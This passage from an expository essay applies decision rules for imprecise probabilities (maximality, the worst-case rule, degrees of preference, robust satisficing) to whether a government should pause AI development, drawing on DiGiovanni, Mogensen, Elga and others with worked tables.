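All these guarantees require at least one of the agent's candidate hypotheses to be true. Kosoy's requirement is weaker than Cohen and Hutter's, because it counts a hypothesis as true even if it leaves most of the world undescribed. Adding the hypothesis that anything can happen would always meet the requirement, but that hypothesis guarantees only the worst possible reward. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and that a low-regret agent earns on average about as much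 as the best guarantee among them. The agent's reward is therefore protected only to the extent that some true hypothesis rules out bad outcomes.

A regret bound is also informative only over many rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bound after N rounds is 10√N, it rules nothing out until N exceeds 100, because regret cannot exceed N. The arrival of transformative AI is a single event, and a forecaster who counts each year since 1956 as a round has about 70 rounds, too few for this bound to rule anything out.

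Those rounds can still separate some hypotheses about the date. Suppose one hypothesis keeps the yearly chance of arrival between 0 and 5%, another keeps it between 20% and 40%, and the chance can vary freely from year to year within each range. The probability of ten years without AI is at most 11% under the second hypothesis but can be as high as 100% under the first, so ten such years count against the second. However, as with the moving-rate set, a third hypothesis fits those years as well as the first does. It keeps the chance in the lower range for ten years and in the higher range from then on. Only a judgement made in advance can exclude the third hypothesis.

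Observations made before AI arrives cannot distinguish between hypotheses that agree until then and differ about what follows. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic model is one such hypothesis, and their safety theorem works because the data cannot rule it out. The theorem can therefore apply to an event that happens once, provided that the agent could cause the event and the pessimistic model has enough initial weight. It does not help predict when others will build transformative AI.

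## Whether to pause AI when the long-run effects are unclear

A government that expects transformative AI soon could try to delay it by halting work on more capable systems. Such a pause might lower or raise existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. In a running example from the debate over Anthony DiGiovanni's defense of imprecise beliefs, the probability that a pause lowers this risk is anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65.

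Suppose a pause is worth +1 if it lowers the risk and −1 if it raises it, while not pausing is worth 0. If p is the probability that a pause lowers the risk, the expected value of pausing is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which runs from −0.1 to 0.3 as p goes from 0.45 to 0.65. The two options have equal expected value at p = 1/2, which is inside that interval. Maximality permits both options because pausing is better at p = 0.65 and worse at p = 0.45.

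### Choosing which option counts as zero

The worst-case rule does give an answer, but the answer depends on which option has the fixed score of 0.

| | Pause lowers risk | Pause raises risk | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: pause | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Version 1: do not pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2: pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2: do not pause | −1 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

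The rule favours not pausing in version 1 and pausing in version 2, although the gaps between the options are the same in both, as they were in Tables 1 and 2. Whenever the interval includes 1/2, the rule favours the option whose value is fixed at 0, because the other option has a negative expected value under some prior. In version 1, the rule would favour not pausing even if the probability that a pause lowers the risk ranged from 0.49 to 0.99.

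A decision-maker can avoid picking a baseline by scoring every outcome on one scale, such as humanity's chance of survival. In both cases below, a pause changes that chance by ten percentage points.

| Chance of survival | Pause lowers risk | Pause raises risk | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: pause | 70% | 80% | 73.5% |
| Case 1: do not pause | 60% | 90% | 70.5% |
| Case 2: pause | 90% | 60% | 73.5% |
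| Case 2: do not pause | 80% | 70% | 74.5% |

In case 1, a pause helps in the more dangerous world, perhaps because AI is hard to make safe and researchers need the time, so the worst-case rule favours pausing. In case 2, a pause backfires in the more dangerous world, perhaps because reckless developers would use it to catch up, so the rule favours not pausing. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to judge which world is more dangerous.

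### The case for suspending judgement

DiGiovanni's essay *Should you go with your best guess?* uses a pause in AI development as its main example. A pause could let safety research catch up and give governments time to prepare. But it could come too early, when the most advanced models are still too different from the dangerous ones for safety work on them to help much. Unused computing power and better algorithms could also accumulate and cause a jump in capabilities afterwards, and the least careful developers might ignore the pause. Someone who weighs all this may be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to help or to harm, and yet not think the two equally likely. DiGiovanni offers the case as an illustration and is not confident that beliefs about a pause should be this indeterminate.

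Suspending judgement differs from assigning a probability of exactly 0.5 in how it responds to weak evidence. An open letter calling for a pause had nearly 34,000 signatures when DiGiovanni wrote. Suppose it reaches 40,000, and that someone defers a little to the people who sign such letters. If this person's probability that a pause lowers the risk had been exactly 0.5, the extra signatures should make them favour a pause. If they had instead suspended judgement, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.65, and the extra signatures are 1.1 times as likely when a pause lowers the risk as when it doesn't, the interval moves only to 0.47 to 0.67, which still includes 0.5. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening.

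People still have to act when maximality permits more than one option. DiGiovanni would choose on the basis of other moral reasons, such as rules against causing harm, or spend more time working out how to choose. On this view, supporting a pause doesn't show that a person secretly believes it will probably help.

The same reasoning applies beyond AI. Philosophers call people "clueless" when they cannot tell which of two actions would have better consequences overall. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), Andreas Mogensen compared giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to Make-a-Wish, a charity for seriously ill children. The malaria charity's bednets may increase population growth, which could affect natural resources, wild animals, innovation and the risk of extinction. The malaria charity is better under some plausible priors and worse under others, so maximality permits either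 gift.

Some philosophers think this conclusion refutes the premises. DiGiovanni answers that maximality still gives sensible advice about ordinary goals, since no plausible prior makes wandering blindly in the road safer than using the pavement. He attributes the conclusion to trying to count every consequence for everyone, however distant. This defends maximality against the charge that it permits everything, but it gives little guidance to a government whose main reason for a pause would be its long-run effects. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* adds that Mogensen introduced maximality without arguing directly that it is better than trusting one's intuition.

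### Objections to maximality

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's view. PhilEvents' *CFP*, the call for entries, summarises that view as the claim that evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse to justify any conclusion about which action does more good. According to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, the competition received 76 essays, and the judges (Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni) did not significantly change their minds.

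One complaint was that maximality uses only the ends of the interval. The expected value of a pause rises steadily with p, so pausing is better under every prior exactly when it is better at both ends. Someone who wants to consider a whole range of views therefore ends up using only the two most extreme. A critic compared this to motivated reasoning, because one can show that two options are both permissible by finding, for each option, a plausible scenario in which it fails, without asking which scenario is more likely.

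Maximality also discards information in the interval. Evidence just over 1.22 times as likely if a pause lowers the risk as if it raises it would move the whole interval above 1/2, while moving it all below 1/2 would take evidence more than 1.86 times as likely if a pause raises the risk. The person is therefore closer to favouring a pause than to opposing one, but maximality gives the same advice as it would if they had a single probability of exactly 1/2.

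One remedy is to weight the priors and take an average. DiGiovanni replies that if the set already describes everything a person believes, weights would add a judgement they don't hold. Equal weights are no more neutral, because the average depends on whether they are applied to probabilities or to odds. That choice hardly matters in this example. Equal weight on all probabilities from 0.45 to 0.65 gives an average probability of 0.55, and equal weight on the corresponding odds gives 0.565. Only weights that clearly favour the low end would support not pausing. The undecided person in DiGiovanni's example would also say "decrease" if forced to guess the effect on risk, but DiGiovanni denies that a forced guess should count as a belief.

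*Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* records a similar exchange. A critic argues that a forecaster who reports a range of 10% to 40% should either settle on one number or state the conditions under which each end applies, in which case a reader with no opinion about those conditions would use 25%. The reply is that this is an objection to imprecise probabilities themselves, not to maximality. That seems right, since anyone who accepts the critic's advice no longer has a set of probabilities to apply a decision rule to.

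Others point out that precise forecasts of geopolitical events do better than chance. DiGiovanni answers that this shows little about how precise a forecast of the far future should be, and cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. But if transformative AI is only a few years away, some of a pause's effects would come within that period.

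### Degrees of preference and coin tosses

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, suggested replacing maximality's yes-or-no result with a degree. One of his measures takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values, subtracts one midpoint from the other, and divides by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In version 1, pausing has a midpoint of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.2, and not pausing has 0 for both, so the measure is 0.5 in favour of pausing. It is the same in version 2. A value above 1 would mean that the ranges did not overlap.

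The measure's ranking of two options can reverse when both have the same background consequences. Vinding gives an example with four extreme priors, under which the background Z is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1.

| Expected value | Prior 1 | Prior 2 | Prior 3 | Prior 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
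| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Clifton thinks this disqualifies the measure as an account of which action is better, since Z is the same for both actions. Vinding thinks a background that changes the range of total outcomes could reasonably matter. Critics and defenders of the worst-case rule disagree about the same thing. The simple pause example avoids the problem because, with only two possibilities, the midpoint rule amounts to using p = 0.55.

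*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions* raises a different difficulty, which is that maximality can permit a harmful option. Suppose an activist can support a pause, oppose it, or spend the time on something slightly harmful, with an expected value of −0.01 under every prior. Maximality permits the harmful option because supporting a pause is worse at p = 0.45 and opposing it is worse at p = 0.65. But tossing a fair coin to choose between supporting and opposing has an expected value of 0 at every p, which is better than −0.01. The essay concludes that people should avoid options that are best under no prior and choose one that is uniquely best under at least one prior.

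This would rule out the harmful option but allow both supporting and opposing a pause. Clifton also thinks that being best under a single prior is a very weak reason to choose an option. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one prior but terrible under another, under which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. And once the coin has landed, the activist no longer has a reason to follow it that holds under every prior.

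### Vague edges

Nobody can say exactly where the interval should end. DiGiovanni accepts that 0.42 to 0.66 might describe the same state of mind as 0.45 to 0.65. That change doesn't affect the verdict, but changing an endpoint near 1/2 can reverse it.

| Interval for p | Expected value of pausing | Maximality | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 to 0.66 | −0.16 to 0.32 | Permits both | 0.08 |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.30 | Permits both | 0.10 |
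| 0.49 to 0.65 | −0.02 to 0.30 | Permits both | 0.14 |
| 0.51 to 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.30 | Requires pausing | 0.16 |

The verdict jumps between the last two rows, while the midpoint barely moves. In version 1 the worst-case rule jumps at the same place.

One proposed fix for these jumps is to ignore a small margin at each end of the interval. Maximality would then require pausing only if the margin exceeded 0.05, a quarter of the interval's width. The disagreement extends beyond the edges of the interval, so ignoring a small margin leaves the question open. Ignoring a larger one is hard to distinguish from choosing a narrower interval to start with.

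The arbitrary ends of an interval are harmless only when they lie well away from the threshold, although DiGiovanni, in a discussion below his essay, treats them as a harmless feature of the notation. Degrees of preference do not avoid vagueness either. One judge, in the judges' comments, calls the boundaries "hopelessly fuzzy" and doubts that people could assign even a degree.

### Two bets in a row

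Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argued against imprecise probabilities by asking what they would lead a person to do. He imagined someone whose probability for a proposition H, say that it will rain tomorrow, spans the range from 0.1 to 0.8. The person learns that two bets on H will be offered one after the other, with no new evidence in between.

| | H is true | H is false | Expected value across the interval |
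|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Anyone who refuses both bets gives up a certain $5. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one, because bet A is attractive below 0.6 and bet B above 0.4. Maximality, applied to each bet separately, permits refusing both, which Elga thought plainly irrational. For stakes of $15 and $10, it would not permit this if the probabilities ranged from 0.45 to 0.65, since bet B has a positive expected value throughout that interval. With a win of $11 and a loss of $10, the same interval would permit refusing both bets on whether a pause lowers the risk.

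Elga considers several ways out. A person could use the midpoint of the interval, but would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as precise as the single probability they refused to give. They could narrow their interval to 0.6 to 0.8 after refusing bet A, but refusing a bet is not evidence about rain. Or they could resolve to take bet B if they have refused bet A. Elga answers that taking bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered bet A earlier, so someone who cares only about money cannot be obliged to take it in one case and not the other.

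Elga originally thought the worst-case rule failed as well, but withdrew this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A person who follows the rule and looks ahead sees that after accepting bet A they would also accept bet B, because holding both guarantees $5 while holding A alone could have an expected value of −$5. If they refused A, they would refuse B too and end with nothing, so they accept both. The example also shows that the rule depends on a baseline, since the person would accept B if they already held A but refuse it if they held nothing.

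The correction makes the worst-case rule defensible only for people who plan ahead, and Elga notes that they will sometimes pay to avoid information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend imprecise probabilities more broadly, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

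The AI safety researcher Nate Soares rejects the worst-case rule because he thinks a single distribution can already do what the rule's supporters want. In a passage quoted by DiGiovanni, he says he values new hypotheses highly, widens his error bars readily and expects his probabilities to vary a great deal. Suppose such a person has p = 0.55 and expects a study to move this to 0.45 or 0.65 with equal chance. Pausing now is worth 0.1. Waiting for the study and then choosing is worth 0.15 if the delay does no harm, because the person will pause only if p rises. Their caution comes from what they expect to learn and doesn't depend on which option scores 0. If no study is possible, they pause at 0.55, which someone who suspends judgement refuses to do.

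James Joyce defends imprecise probabilities as "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Elga quotes this view and illustrates it with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence doesn't seem to justify any particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste, however clever the observer is. The arguments about a pause are similarly unspecific. Joyce's defence supports keeping a set of priors, but it gives no reason to rank options by their lowest expected value.

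### Options that do well enough

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND created Robust Decision Making, another way to choose policies for very uncertain long-term problems. It uses computer simulations to test policies in many possible futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes an early study of carbon taxes and subsidies for energy-efficient technology. The analysts built a model of energy users, selected 1,611 combinations of its uncertain inputs, and identified the five inputs that mattered most. They measured the regret from each policy in each future, then searched for futures that would overturn their recommendation. A tax combined with a subsidy did better than a tax alone when severe climate damage and departures from textbook market assumptions were both at least moderately likely.

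The associated decision rule, robust satisficing, favours the option that does well enough across the widest range of futures. When applied to priors, it favours the option whose expected value is satisfactory under the largest share of them. Mogensen and Thorstad see its appeal as a response to rules such as maximality and the worst-case rule, which let one or two extreme priors outweigh all the rest. But they raise two challenges to it.

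The first problem is that saying an option does well under most priors, or a large "share" of them, requires a measure over the set, and that measure looks like a probability distribution over the priors. Savage pointed out that such a distribution averages out to a single prior, so the planners would then have the precise probability they had said was unavailable.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply based on Joyce's view. If the set as a whole is the right response to the evidence, its members are not rival candidates for one correct probability, so a share of the set is not a probability that any member is correct. They are unsure whether this will persuade people, because planners often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that one of them is correct. The reply fails when the planners count futures instead of priors, because exactly one future will happen.

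The second challenge is to explain why we should choose an option that is good enough under many priors rather than one that is best under many. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the priors to voters. Suppose 60% of voters favour a tax combined with a subsidy and 40% favour a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids this problem because supporters of the combined policy can vote for both versions. Robust satisficing avoids it in the same way, since several options can be good enough under the same prior.

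With equal weight on every p from 0.45 to 0.65, the two approaches give the following results for a pause.

| Criterion | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at least 0 | Pause 75%, do not pause 100% | Pause 100%, do not pause 25% |
| Best of the two options | Pause 75%, do not pause 25% | Pause 75%, do not pause 25% |
| Within 0.05 of the better option | Pause 87.5%, do not pause 37.5% | Pause 87.5%, do not pause 37.5% |

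If "good enough" means an expected value of at least 0, the result depends on the baseline in the same way as under the worst-case rule. A standard based on regret, as in the last row, removes this dependence and favours pausing. Lempert's group often uses such a standard, but Mogensen and Thorstad argue against it. The percentages also depend on the equal weights, so the first challenge applies to every row.

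### What would settle the question

With equal stakes, pausing is better under every prior only if every p in the set is above 1/2, and not pausing is better under every prior only if every p is below 1/2. Unequal stakes could also settle the choice, as in the choice about preparing for AI. If a successful pause does more than 1.22 times as much good as a failed one does harm, the threshold for p falls below 0.45, and pausing is better under every prior. If a failed pause does more than 1.86 times as much harm as a successful one does good, the threshold rises above 0.65, and not pausing is better under every prior.

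Evidence about compliance could narrow the set of priors. Suppose a pause has an 80% chance of lowering the risk if all leading developers comply and a 30% chance if some do not. If the probability q of full compliance lies between 0.3 and 0.7, then the probability that a pause lowers the risk, p = 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q), ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. Pausing is better when q exceeds 0.4. A decision-maker would therefore need to exclude only the priors that put full compliance at 40% or less, for example by studying how well inspectors could detect large training runs.

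A government could also make the pause conditional on all the leading developers complying, if it can commit to that condition and check compliance before the pause starts. With not pausing scored as 0, the conditional pause is worth 0.6 if they comply and 0 if they do not, so its expected value is 0.6q, which is between 0.18 and 0.42. It is better than not pausing under every prior, and better than an unconditional pause by 0.4(1 − q). Maximality and the worst-case rule both select it, whichever option is scored as 0.

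This result no longer depends on how likely compliance is, as long as compliance is possible, but it assumes that a pause with full compliance is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it. If the set includes priors that put the chance of lowering the risk below one half, perhaps because capabilities could jump when the pause ends, then whether to adopt the conditional pause is undecided too. DiGiovanni warns that research into the tractable parts of such a question may be futile, since the answer still depends on the intractable ones. For example, better monitoring of developers would not help a government decide if it could not exclude those priors.
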